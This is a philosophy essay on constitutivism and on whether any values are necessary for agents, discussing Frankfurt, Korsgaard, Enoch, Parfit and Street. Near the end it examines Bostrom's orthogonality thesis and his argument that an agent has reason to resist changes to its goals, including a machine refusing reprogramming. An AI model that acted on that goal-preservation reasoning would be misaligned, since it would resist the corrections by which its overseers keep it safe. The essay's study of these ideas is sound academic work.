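Even if the doctor cannot give up honesty, her valuing it still depends on her history. Frankfurt doesn't think the origin of an attitude matters, and he has maintained that higher-order volitions would keep their authority even if they were implanted directly in someone. Davenport finds this highly counterintuitive. How much the dependence matters varies with what else supports the value. The doctor's belief about washing her hands depends on when she was born, but this doesn't bother her because she has evidence for it. If she also has a reason to be honest, such as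 what her patients are owed, the accident of her strict school or good supervisors is only how she came to appreciate that reason. On Frankfurt's account there is no such independent reason, so the accident explains more of why she values honesty.

As for content, the necessities that people share rule out some values for nearly all human beings. A personal necessity does not limit what anyone else can value, because the sadist and the man at the window can be as wholehearted as the doctor. Necessity also gives the doctor no reason to love honesty in the first place, though it gives her many reasons once she does. Wolf, Davenport and Taylor each try to say where the first reason might come from, and Chang relies on such reasons existing, but none of their arguments requires that the doctor be unable to give up honesty.

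Being unable to give up honesty helps the doctor least when she has to defend it to someone who doesn't share it. If she tells the sadist "I can't do otherwise," he may believe that she is sincere and that there is no point in offering her money. But this gives him no reason to be honest himself, just as she has no reason to become cruel when he says the same about his cruelty. To persuade him, she would have to appeal to something he already cares about. She could be sure of being able to do that with everyone only if there were something everyone had to care about.

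## Are there values that every agent must have?

The doctor must value honesty to be the person she is, and the sadist could say the same about his cruelty. Neither "must" applies to the other person. But both are agents, meaning they can think about what to do and act for reasons. If there is a particular value that people must hold to be agents at all, the doctor and the sadist already share it, and she could appeal to it when she argues with him.

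The doctor's claim rested on the statement that, necessarily, whoever has the practical identity of a truthful doctor values honesty. To get a value that everyone shares, we would need to replace that identity with agency. Let A(x) mean that x is an agent, and let V(x) now mean that x has the value in question:

□ (for every x, A(x) → V(x))

If this formula is true of some value, then anyone who can wonder what to do has that value, including the sadist, since he is an agent. The doctor's statement implies nothing about the sadist, because he isn't a truthful doctor.

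Philosophers who hope to find a value or norm that binds every agent hold a version of constitutivism. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes it as a family of views that try to ground norms in whatever is constitutive of action and agency. The usual comparison is with chess. Someone who pushes the pieces around to make a pretty pattern isn't playing chess, because playing chess involves trying to checkmate the opponent. Constitutivists think that acting also involves some aim or principle. The necessities that Frankfurt thought nearly everyone shares are different because they belong to human nature. He allowed that someone who lacked them could still act.

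### Korsgaard's argument

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the lectures that Korsgaard gave in 1992 as *The Sources of Normativity* and later expanded into her book. By "humanity" she means the capacity to reflect on one's impulses and govern oneself, not kindness. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them. To go on, they need something they can accept as a reason.
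2. What they accept as a reason depends on their practical identities. The doctor has a reason to answer a patient truthfully because she values herself as a truthful doctor.
3. These particular identities are contingent. She could give up any one of them.
4. She can't do without all of them. She would then have no reasons, and a reflective being can't act without reasons.
5. She needs some practical identity because she is human, and being human isn't a role she could give up. Her particular identities can go on giving her reasons only if she thinks it matters whether human beings live up to such identities.
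6. So she must value her own humanity if she is to act at all.
7. So she must also value the humanity of other people.

It is hard to deny that the first step applies to anyone wondering what to do. Korsgaard thinks it applies even to people who act on every passing impulse, because they treat the desire of the moment as a reason, which is itself a principle.

The second step is more controversial. Susan Wolf could say that a frightened man's need for the truth gives his doctor a reason to tell him, however the doctor thinks of herself. If so, the doctor could lose all her practical identities and still have reasons, and the argument would fail at step 4. Korsgaard replies that people believe in such independent reasons only because they are already confident that moral claims are justified. That may be why they believe in them, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

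The philosopher G. A. Cohen also thought Korsgaard exaggerated the connection between obligation and identity. In a passage that Matthew Wang Downing quotes on his blog, Cohen says he could give nothing to help people dying far away and still be himself in every sense that matters. He would feel bad, but he might also think this was typical of him. He suspects he would be more likely to lose his sense of who he is if he suddenly became very generous.

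### From needing an identity to valuing humanity

Steps 5 and 6 adapt an argument of Kant's. As Korsgaard presents it, Kant noticed that people treat things as important because those things matter to them, and he inferred that people must regard themselves as important too. Frankfurt accepts something like Kant's starting point, since he thinks things become important to people because people care about them, but he doesn't conclude that people must regard themselves as important.

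The inference isn't valid in general. A lottery machine determines which ticket is worth a million pounds, but it doesn't follow that the machine is worth anything. Korsgaard could answer that the doctor can't think of herself as such a machine while she is deciding what to do. In the later essay *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard says that we treat the things that are good for us as good absolutely, in a way that makes them worth pursuing, and that by doing this we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves.

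This is plausible when the doctor takes her own need for sleep as a reason to go home. It is less plausible for a father who drives his daughter to the station. He may be so depressed that he thinks he doesn't matter, and still think that she does. Korsgaard would have to say that he values his humanity without realising it, because he takes his own concern for his daughter seriously. But he might say that he is taking his daughter seriously, and that his concern matters only because it gets her to the train.

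A recent article, *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value*, interprets the universal value as the practical identity of a potential citizen in a "kingdom of ends", Kant's name for a community of all rational beings, rather than as freedom in itself. This would make it easier to extend the argument to other people, since a citizen has fellow citizens, but it would also make step 6 harder to establish. Korsgaard says in her lectures that someone might instead think of herself as the steward of her own interests, and that a further argument is needed to show what is wrong with stopping there.

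### From one's own humanity to other people's

Suppose the sadist accepts that he must value his own humanity. Korsgaard agrees with her critics that consistency alone doesn't require him to value everyone else's. He has to admit that other people's humanity matters to them as his matters to him, but it doesn't follow that theirs has to matter to him. Two people bidding for the same house can each see that the other has a good reason to want it without feeling any pressure to let the other have it.

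Korsgaard therefore turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language, meaning one that nobody else could understand. Suppose someone uses the sign "S" for a sensation that they can identify only as whatever makes them want to say "S". They could never use the sign wrongly, so it wouldn't mean anything. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons. If someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for them to go wrong by failing to do it. She concludes that reasons, like meanings, can't be essentially private.

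She also thinks we underestimate how easily other people can get into our thoughts. If someone says "Picture a yellow spot" in a language you know, you will probably picture one before you can decide whether to. If a stranger calls your name, you stop, and if you then walk on, you are ignoring them.

These are good grounds for thinking that people can share their reasons, but Korsgaard needs to show that they must. The sadist could hear someone beg him to stop, understand why, and enjoy himself more because he understands. Some kinds of cruelty depend on such understanding. He can grasp his victim's point of view, but it doesn't follow that he must treat the victim's reasons as his own.

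Even if step 7 succeeded, Korsgaard would need to say more about this sadist, because he tortures animals and she thinks our obligations to other living things need a separate argument. She also says that valuing humanity wouldn't abolish people's narrower obligations or always override them. So her argument, if it works, shows that everyone shares one value and is committed to moral laws, but it leaves open how to settle conflicts between those laws and people's other commitments.

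### Cohen's Mafioso

Cohen's best-known objection, in his commentary in Korsgaard's book, is that practical identities can bind people to do terrible things. He imagines an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. This man doesn't think he should relieve suffering just because it is suffering, or keep promises just because they are promises. Sometimes his code requires him to do something hideous. He is tempted not to do it, but he steels himself, because if he backed out he would no longer be the man he takes himself to be.

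Suppose a Mafioso's code requires him to kill an informer. He values himself under a description, and sparing the informer would violate it. Korsgaard explains a parent's obligation not to abandon a baby in the same way, so the Mafioso seems to have an obligation to commit murder.

In her reply, Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso's obligation is real in a sense, since he would be failing by a standard he has made his own. But she thinks he ought to keep reflecting. If he asked why it matters that he should be strong and honourable, he would find that it depends on the value of his humanity. He would then have to recognise the same value in the informer, so he has a deeper obligation to stop being a Mafioso.

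This reply depends on the most controversial part of her argument. If the Mafioso can value his own humanity without valuing the informer's, further reflection won't change what he is obliged to do. It may help to say that real criminals usually haven't thought very hard about their codes, but Cohen could suppose that his Mafioso has. Many people would also say that the man never had an obligation to kill and only thought he did.

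Velleman's essay "Willing the Law" suggests another way to describe such a man. It discusses Bernard Williams's example of a husband who treats his wife badly and says he doesn't care. A strict Kantian would insist that the husband has reasons to be nicer but fails to respond to them. Velleman is tempted to concede that the husband has no such reasons, given the sort of man he is, and to say that it is an irrational sort of man to be. The husband presumably has some reason to stay in the marriage, so his projects conflict, which makes it hard for him to decide well about anything that involves his wife.

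Velleman thinks Korsgaard comes close to a view of this kind. If we apply it to the Mafioso, we can say that he has most reason to kill the informer, and still criticise him for having the identity that gives him those reasons. But the criticism requires a conflict within his identity. A Mafioso who loved his family and felt sick after every killing might have one. If everything he cared about fitted his code, we would need Korsgaard's argument again to show that he was irrational.

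Cohen's other objection helps explain why Korsgaard wants at least one identity that nobody can give up. If the doctor makes laws for herself, she can apparently repeal them. Cohen writes, in a sentence Velleman quotes, "There's not much 'must' in a 'must' that you can readily get rid of." Korsgaard answers that the doctor can't change her mind without a reason, because someone who changes her mind at random never made it up in the first place. Velleman replies that reasons are too easy to find if we can make them ourselves. People on a diet sometimes let themselves overeat because it is Tuesday. If valuing humanity is a condition of acting at all, the doctor can't exempt herself from it by inventing a reason.

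### Making sense to oneself

Velleman offers a less demanding account of what every agent must want. He thinks that people who act for reasons are always trying, among other things, to make sense to themselves. A reason for an action is a way of thinking about it that makes it intelligible to the person who does it, given their motives, circumstances and view of themselves.

Velleman borrows an example of a boy who is tempted to lie to his parents so that he can go on holiday with his friends. The boy wants to go, but he also needs to be able to understand himself as someone who would tell this lie. If he can find a story in which telling it makes sense, his practical reason allows it. Otherwise, his need to understand himself holds him back, and Velleman thinks this is what it means for reason to oppose a desire.

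Velleman finds some support for this in psychology. Daniel Wegner, Robin Vallacher and their colleagues gave people a clerical task and then suggested ways of describing it, such as helping the experimenter or earning extra credit. People who had been thinking of the task as making marks on paper were more likely to accept these descriptions. They then tended to prefer future experiments that matched the description they had accepted. This is some evidence that people like to act in ways that fit what they think they are doing. It doesn't show that nobody could act without this motive. Showing that would take a philosophical argument.

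He argues that people can't detach themselves from their wish to understand themselves. An addict can think of a craving as something alien that is driving him. But if he tried to think of his wish for self-understanding in the same way, he would be trying to understand himself, so the wish would still be motivating him.

If Velleman is right, the sadist and the doctor both want to make sense to themselves, but this gives the doctor very little basis for arguing against him. Torturing animals makes sense to the sadist, since he knows that he is cruel and enjoys it. Velleman considers a similar problem about a lazy man, whose avoidance of work seems to make sense because he knows he is lazy. He answers that calling yourself lazy rather than easygoing means disapproving of yourself, and that doing something while condemning it isn't altogether intelligible. That may help with the lazy man,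 but the sadist doesn't condemn his cruelty.

Velleman admits that the process that stops one boy from lying can lead another to lie. He says that his theory must explain why it is more rational to think of oneself as honest than as dishonest, and that he has tried to do this elsewhere. According to Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), Velleman also allows that some people might understand themselves through stories and others through psychological causes, and that the choice between these could be arbitrary.

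### Looking for resistance

In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), Paul Katsafanas develops a version of constitutivism from Nietzsche's idea of the will to power. He argues that action has two constitutive aims. The first is to approve of what one is doing, in a way that would survive learning more about the motives behind it. The second is to encounter and overcome resistance. Katsafanas thinks that drives such as curiosity and aggression aim at their own expression more than at any particular result, and that expressing them involves looking for obstacles, as a climber wants to climb the mountain and not just be at the top.

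The first aim might be a problem for people who don't understand themselves. If the sadist approved of his cruelty only because he mistook it for scientific curiosity, he might stop approving of it once he learned the truth. But a sadist who already understood himself could continue to approve of his cruelty. The second aim would give everyone some reason to prefer challenging activities. The doctor might meet more resistance when telling a frightened man the truth than when comforting him with a lie, but the sadist might also prefer an animal that fought back.

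It is also unclear whether every action has this second aim. When the doctor took the first pill, she wanted to sleep, and she would presumably have been pleased to meet no resistance. Katsafanas could say that the drives behind her action seek resistance in general, even if she doesn't want it on this occasion. But then the aim may give her little guidance about what to do.

Korsgaard's conclusion would give the doctor much more to say to the sadist than either of these aims would. But it is much easier to imagine someone who acts without valuing other people's humanity than someone who acts without any idea of what they are doing.

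### Why be an agent?

David Enoch thinks the strategy fails whatever the constitutive aim is. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), he imagines someone who hears Korsgaard's theory that agents aim to constitute themselves and replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." This person is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim that makes someone an agent.

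Enoch's point is easier to see with chess. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, imagines playing in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct move in the game, but it isn't what the player should do. The rules and aim of chess matter to someone only if they have a reason to play. If agency is similar, constitutivists can establish only a conditional claim:

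If someone has a reason to be an agent, they have a reason to do what agency requires.

Philosophers who derive values from what agency requires would need some other source for the reason to be an agent. So even if Korsgaard showed that nobody can act without valuing humanity, a "shmagent", who is like an agent but lacks the values agency requires, could ask why he should act when he could "shmact" instead.

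Ferrero replies that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable in two ways. First, every other activity falls under it, since anyone who plays chess, practises medicine or pretends to do either is acting. Second, people can't suspend their agency while they ask whether they should be agents. A chess player can stop playing to think about whether to continue, but someone who thinks about whether to be an agent is looking for reasons and weighing them, which is what agents do. Even someone considering suicide is an agent while deciding.

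Ferrero agrees that something completely indifferent to the standards of agency could exist, but he argues that it couldn't raise an objection. If it made the sounds of Enoch's speech, it would threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot that had learned the same words. Velleman similarly replies that someone who lacks the aim of agency isn't engaged in practical reasoning and so can't demand reasons.

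Silverstein thinks Enoch is wrong, but that "inescapable" is the wrong word for agency. People stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. A person can't deliberately stop being an agent without performing one last action, but he also can't leave his office without first doing something in it, and that doesn't make the office inescapable.

Silverstein's reply instead depends on whether the question is about an agent. An agent can sensibly ask whether to go on being one. A patient choosing between a local and a general anaesthetic faces a small version of this question, and a soldier deciding whether to throw himself on a grenade faces a much graver one. The standards of agency already apply to both of them, and those standards aren't undermined if they sometimes support giving up agency. But Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense when it is about someone who isn't an agent. On the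 views Enoch is attacking, squirrels, for example, don't act for reasons, so there is no question of what reasons they have.

*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* also rejects the demand for a reason to be an agent. According to this article, the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they had no further reason to be agents.

### Enoch's rejoinder

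Enoch replies that even if nobody can avoid being an agent, it doesn't follow that the aim of agency has any authority. People can't avoid ageing, but this gives them no reason to try to do it well. In his first paper, he suggested that someone might play an inescapable game half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero objects that a person can play chess this way, going through the motions for some other purpose, but can't be an agent this way, because pretending to be an agent is itself an action.

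Enoch also thinks he doesn't need to find a real shmagent. A sceptic's challenge can bring out a problem in our own beliefs even if no sceptic exists. The question "Why should I be an agent?" seems to make sense before we have said anything about the aims of the person asking. Silverstein replies that this is because we hear it as a question about an agent.

But the two agree on one way the constitutivist could succeed. Silverstein reports that Enoch allows for a different kind of explanation, in which to be a reason is just to be suitably related to the aim of action. If this were true, no further question would remain, just as nobody needs a reason to count H₂O as water.

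This would be hard to show. Suppose the sadist can't act without trying to make sense to himself. He could still ask why making sense, rather than having fun, should decide what he does. He isn't claiming to be a shmagent, so we can't answer him by saying that only agents can ask for reasons. Ferrero would probably treat his question as an objection to Velleman's account of agency, not to constitutivism in general. This seems fair, but the general strategy is easiest to defend when it has no implications for what the sadist should do. To say what everyone must value, constitutivists need a particular account of agency.

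### Why be oneself?

Someone could ask the doctor a question like Enoch's. She says she must value honesty to be herself, but why should she care about being herself? Perhaps she could be just as happy being someone very like her who didn't mind lying.

The comparison with chess works much better for the doctor's commitment to honesty than it does for agency. After the second pill, she is no longer committed to honesty, but she can still think, act for reasons and ask whether to take the antidote. So she can't reply that anyone who asks the question must already value honesty. If honesty had authority over her only because it made her who she was, she would need a reason to be that person, much as a chess player needs a reason to play.

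The objection is weaker against Frankfurt. Constitutivists look for something that binds everyone, so their project would fail if someone could be indifferent to it and still have reasons. Frankfurt never claimed that the doctor's love of honesty gave anyone else a reason to be honest. While she loves honesty wholeheartedly, she isn't indifferent to it. If she stops loving it, he can accept that she no longer has the reasons that came from that love.

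If the doctor is thinking about her patient and not her own integrity, as Scanlon suggested, she may also have a simpler answer, which is to admit that she doesn't care very much about being herself. A constitutivist can't give up the appeal to agency so easily, because agency is supposed to explain why the value has authority over everyone.

Someone might ask more broadly why the doctor should have any commitments at all. This is much closer to Enoch's question about agency, and the reply from inescapability is stronger here. She can question her honesty in light of what kindness requires, and her kindness in light of what she owes to the truth. But, as Watson pointed out, she can't disown all her values at once and still have a standpoint from which to judge. So she can't reason her way to having no commitments without relying on some of them. This still gives her no reason to prefer being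 honest to being the woman who doesn't want the antidote.

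## Could a coherent agent value anything at all?

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he says it isn't for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thinks a listener who took him seriously would keep asking whether the mud stands for something, whether he enjoys it in some way, or whether he would simply like to have something of his own. A yes to any of these questions would give what she calls a desirability characterisation, a description of what the person sees as good or attractive in the thing. If he can't offer one, she doubts that we can make sense of his claim to want the mud.

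This condition is easy to meet. If the man said that the mud smelled like the river where he learned to swim, we would stop asking why he wanted it. The sadist meets it too, because he can say that he enjoys the animals' pain, and we understand him. So Anscombe's example limits how someone can want a thing more than what they can want.

It may not even show that much about wanting. Some people crave earth or chalk but see nothing attractive about eating it. They still want to eat it in the broad sense of "want", and the man wants his mud in the same sense. Anscombe's point is more convincing about valuing. It would be very odd to say that the man valued the mud, or thought it mattered, if he saw nothing good about it.

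Derek Parfit's best-known example of a strange preference, from *Reasons and Persons*, raises a different problem. A man cares about pain and pleasure in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no theory about Tuesdays, and he knows the pain will hurt just as much. Parfit calls this indifference "a bare fact".

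Unlike the man with the mud, this man can say what is desirable about avoiding pain. But we can't understand why the day should make a difference. Parfit uses him to argue that a preference can be irrational even if it involves no false belief and no contradiction. The fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. If Parfit is right, Hume was wrong to think that reason sets no limits on what people can prefer, and these limits, unlike Frankfurt's, don't depend on human nature.

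### Paying to suffer on Tuesday

It is surprisingly hard to find anything incoherent in the man's preferences on a given Monday. Suppose he scores each painful outcome o by multiplying its severity by a weight for the day:

V(o) = −severity(o) × w(day)

The weight is 0 for Tuesdays and 1 for every other day. An agonising operation on Tuesday, with severity 100, scores 0. A pinprick on Wednesday, with severity 1, scores −1, so he prefers the operation. His ranking is complete and transitive, as any ranking by a single number must be. We could write a similar formula for someone who cared only about mud or only about cruelty.

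Parfit says that the man he imagines cares about his pain in the normal way during each Tuesday, so his preferences change when Tuesday arrives. Suppose a hospital has booked him for a mild procedure on Wednesday. On Monday, he pays £10 to exchange it for an agonising one on Tuesday. Just after midnight he is horrified, and pays another £10 to change it back. He has his original booking again, but £20 less. If he foresees this, he might spend more money on Monday to make the Tuesday booking irrevocable.

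Sharon Street discusses Parfit's man in her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, she distinguishes two ways of filling in the story. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, as in the hospital example. She points out that his earlier and later stages are then effectively at war, with the Monday man plotting to make the Tuesday man suffer and the Tuesday man trying to undo the plot. Chappell adds that it is almost as if a new agent took over the body each Tuesday. Because the man is hardly one coherent agent, this version is a poor test of whether a coherent agent could have such a preference.

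In the second version, the man doesn't care about Tuesday's pain before, during or after Tuesday. Street calls him Indy and suggests that some bizarre evolutionary history gave him regular psychological cycles. Every seventh day he becomes detached from pain, rather like a Buddhist monk who walks calmly over hot coals. He feels the pain, but it doesn't trouble him, so he doesn't suffer as other people would.

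Indy never pays to undo a booking. He has nothing to regret, and it seems quite sensible for him to schedule his operations for the day when they won't bother him. Street argues that people call such a man irrational because they imagine someone like themselves with one inexplicable gap in what he cares about. Once we describe a coherent person in detail, he is very unlike us, and it is no longer obvious that he is making a mistake.

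### Has the description changed the example?

Chappell objects that Indy's indifference to pain merely coincides with Tuesday, and that the day isn't his reason for it. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one morning that he no longer minded his pain, and only then infer that it was Tuesday. He seems to have the ordinary preference for having his pains when they won't make him suffer.

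To separate the two things, Chappell imagines a machine that produces experiences. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The machine would make the Tuesday suffering exactly as bad as it would be on any other day, if necessary by making him believe that it was Wednesday. Someone truly indifferent to future Tuesdays would choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell thinks that he is as irrational as Parfit said and that his earlier reasonableness was an illusion.

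This is a good objection to using Indy as a defence of Parfit's man. The added detail made Indy intelligible by removing the suffering, much as a story about the river makes the man with the mud intelligible by giving him something other than plain mud to want. We learn that people with very odd preferences often have an ordinary preference underneath, but not whether someone could reasonably have the odd preference itself.

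But the machine doesn't show that the man who chooses intense suffering is incoherent. He can apply the same formula, with the same weight of 0, without contradicting any of his other attitudes. Chappell relies on the intuition that suffering matters equally whatever the day, which most of us share. Street could reply that this intuition reveals what we care about. We also have to imagine a man who screams through the ordeal because he thinks it is Wednesday, learns the truth afterwards and sincerely says that it didn't matter. Other people would think him mad, but that can't be the only test of whether he is irrational.

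### Reasons from where someone stands

Street's defence of such people follows from a general theory of reasons, which she calls Humean constructivism. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard philosophy seminar, sets it out step by step. On her view, what makes X a reason for someone to do something is that the judgement that X is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. She holds that no reasons exist independently of evaluative attitudes.

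The scrutiny depends on what it takes to judge something a reason at all. Suppose a woman says that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that a plane is the only way to get there in time, and that she has no reason to board a plane. Street thinks nobody can hold all three judgements together in full awareness. If the woman means the last one, she doesn't really think she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately. If she hasn't realised that a plane is the only way, she still has a reason to board one, because her own judgements imply it.

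People's judgements also conflict in ways they don't notice. The handout describes Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street settles such conflicts by asking which judgement is more deeply the person's own, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her web of judgements. By that test, Beth presumably has conclusive reason not to eat the chilli.

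Street's justification involves the second sense of "values". She argues that we are asking about this agent's reasons, not someone else's, and that an agent is, in an important sense, to be identified with her strongest and most central values. If the doctor could win her prize only by lying to her patients, and honesty is more central to her values than the prize, then she has conclusive reason not to lie. By the same reasoning, the sadist has conclusive reason to be cruel if cruelty is his most central value.

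The handout objects that Street claims only to describe what valuing is, yet relies on a claim about what people ought to do. If Ann judges that Bob must get to Rome, and a plane is the only way, then her judgement implies that Bob has a reason to board one. But Ann may be wrong about Bob, so it doesn't follow that he has that reason. Even when Ann judges her own case, it takes further argument to show that she has the reason her judgement implies. Saying that her central values are who she is doesn't supply that argument, because someone could accept this and still ask why her reasons should depend on who she is.

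Street accepts that her theory doesn't guarantee everyone a reason to be moral. In *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, Street (2012) rejects the hope that everyone who values anything must, on reflection, value humanity. If that "must" refers to a reason that holds whatever anyone thinks, the Kantian has become a realist. If it only follows from what the word "agent" means, it resembles the statement that parents have children, which gives nobody a reason to have any. Street gives the example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who has thought everything through and still wants to torture people. On her theory, he has reason to do it. The rest of us have reason to stop him, given what we value, but we can't truthfully tell him he has overlooked something.

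### The realist's answer

Realists think a coherent agent can still be wrong about what matters, just as a consistent account of history can describe events that never happened. On this view, agony is bad no matter which day it occurs, and torture is bad whatever Caligula's other values imply.

Street challenges realists to explain how we could know the moral facts. In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell reconstructs the challenge from two premises: agents with very different moral views can all be coherent, and the moral facts, if there are any, played no part in causing our views. Upbringing and natural selection would have given us the same convictions whatever the moral facts had been. It would then be what Street calls a "striking coincidence" if our convictions were even roughly correct.

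One answer appears in the comments on *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), in a reply to a reader with a similar worry. We can assess some of our beliefs about value in light of others, but it may be too much to demand a defence of all of them at once from premises outside the system. Alternatively, what matters about a system of beliefs is the system itself, including whether it is accurate, and not how people came to hold it.

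The demand for an outside defence seems excessive, since nobody could meet it for their beliefs about the physical world either. But the reply leaves the realist and Caligula in similar positions, because Caligula can also test his values against one another and add that his system reflects the facts. The realist will say he is wrong, and she may well be right if realism is true, but she can't show him that without using convictions he lacks.

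But realists needn't hold that everyone should value the same things. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* argues that differences in how people respond to value don't rule out realism, even about food, and even when the responses can't in principle be reconciled. A violinist and a gardener could each be responding to something really worth loving. Realists object to Caligula and the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays, but not to everyone whose loves are unusual.

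### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Street and the realist disagree about whether a coherent agent with monstrous values would be making a mistake, but they can agree that such an agent is possible. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, a claim about possibility that is meant to hold whichever of them is right: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." That is, nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal.

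By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His examples of final goals for an artificial mind include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi for ever. The "nearly" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system might not be able to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

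Bostrom uses Parfit's man as one of his examples. He takes no position on whether the man is irrational, because the man could plan his painful Tuesdays with great skill either way. The thesis also doesn't require Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a mind could be extremely good at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them, or have other desires strong enough to override them.

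The thesis concerns "values" in the first sense, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Let i be a level of intelligence and g a final goal, and let ◇ mean "possibly". Leaving aside the exceptions, the thesis says:

for every i and g, ◇ (some agent has intelligence i and final goal g)

This is a claim about which minds there could be. It doesn't follow that a particular agent a, who now has goal g, could exchange it for another goal h:

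◇ (a has final goal h)

There could be a doctor just as clever as ours who cared nothing for honesty. Whether our doctor could become her is a separate question that depends on facts about our doctor. The thesis also doesn't imply anything about how often a given combination will occur or how easy it would be to build.

### Protecting a goal

Bostrom argues that if an agent wants something to happen in the future, it will usually be more likely to happen if the agent still wants it then, so the agent has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals. A machine that wants to count sand has a reason to refuse a program that would make it prefer counting leaves, just as someone who wants children might refuse a pill that removed that wish.

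He lists several exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its word so that others will trust it in a bargain. It might choose its goals to please or frustrate other agents who care what those goals are. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. And if part of its goal takes a lot of resources to store and will hardly ever make a difference, it may do better to delete that part.

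Such a reason to keep a goal is instrumental, and it applies to trivial goals as much as to profound ones. The doctor had some such reason to keep wanting her prize, but a night's sleep outweighed it. The same kind of reason can also favor giving up a goal. If a better machine will count all the sand on Boracay once this one agrees to want something else, this one should agree, because more sand will get counted.

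A similar offer would affect the doctor differently. Suppose three dishonest colleagues would become honest for life if she took the second pill. If she only wanted more honesty in the world, she would have a strong reason to accept, but if she loves honesty in Frankfurt's sense, she may be unable to consider accepting. Refusing wouldn't prove that honesty is constitutive, because she might just have the final goal of never lying herself, which the offer wouldn't serve. But it would show that she doesn't merely want more honesty in the world.

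In one passage, Bostrom comes closer to the idea that goals make an agent what it is. Advanced software might copy itself, swap memories and rewrite its own personality. He suggests that, for some purposes, it might then be better to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories, and that keeping the same goals could be a key aspect of survival. If we count agents this way, an agent that changed all its final goals would cease to exist, even though the same software would still be running. As with the truthful doctor, this follows from the description alone.

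### The will to think

Some critics think intelligence can't be so independent of what an agent wants. The philosopher Nick Land argues in his essay "Stupid Monsters" that "there can be no production of thinking without production of a will-to-think." On his view, a mind becomes more intelligent by acting on itself, so it has to want to think. He concludes that we can't realistically imagine a superintelligent mind devoted to something as dull as paperclips.

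In 2026, LessWrong users argued about this at length after a writer who posts as lumpenspace published an essay against orthogonality. Lumpenspace conceded that very strange minds are possible, but disputed the expectation that a mind could reflect on itself, improve itself and compete with others while keeping a crude goal it had picked up in training. Lumpenspace argued that among competing minds, those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent will tend to win.

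A critic in the discussion answered that the orthogonality thesis was never about which minds competition would favour. Even the stronger form that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has distinguished is only the claim that a designer who understood intelligence deeply could build a mind with a given goal with no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Competition, of course, makes some goals more likely than others. The reply seems right about what is possible, but it does not count against lumpenspace's prediction.

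Land's own claim is more interesting here because it concerns what intelligence requires. If every intelligent agent had to value thinking, they would all share at least one value, much as constitutivists hope. A second critic objected that Land seemed to move from "an intelligent mind must want to think" to "it can't want anything else for its own sake". The critic accepted that many goals need a mind that keeps growing. Two people who want to be friends forever, for example, may have to keep developing to avoid boring each other. But wanting to think doesn't stop them from wanting the friendship too.

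A commenter sympathetic to Land replied that the wish to think has to be a drive that no other drive can override, but needn't be a final goal. They described a mind that wants paperclips, spends nearly the whole history of the universe improving its intelligence, and starts making paperclips just before the end. They considered this an edge case and questioned its plausibility. But if such a mind is possible, an intelligent agent can want to think merely as a means to another goal, and the will to think hardly limits what its final goals can be.

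The sympathetic commenter also suggested that a mind might have one simple part that scores possible futures and other parts that grow much cleverer. The clever parts could develop aims of their own and get around the simple one. Some minds may be quite likely to lose a goal this way, but that doesn't show that a mind which kept the goal would be incoherent.

The second critic asked why values should count for less because other minds don't converge on them. The commenter answered that calling something good is different from saying you want it, and that a thing isn't good just because it seems good to the speaker, any more than the answer to a sum is right because it seems right.

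Both sides of the dispute about Caligula can accept the remark. A realist will say that "good" refers to facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street can distinguish wanting a thing from judging that there is reason to promote it, and still say that the judgement's truth depends on the person's other judgements. The remark also gives no reason to think that what many minds would agree on is better. Preferring universal values to local ones is itself a preference, and the second critic may not share it.

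### Where the limits come from

Coherence limits which values an agent can combine. The woman who must get to Rome can't coherently see every way of getting there as pointless. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wondered whether a mind could pursue the goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing four is a prime number, since the false belief might spoil its engineering. Another suspected that some grand goals contain unnoticed contradictions. An agent who discovered one would have to revise the goal. But valuing mud, cruelty or painless Wednesdays involves no such contradiction, so coherence alone doesn't rule it out.

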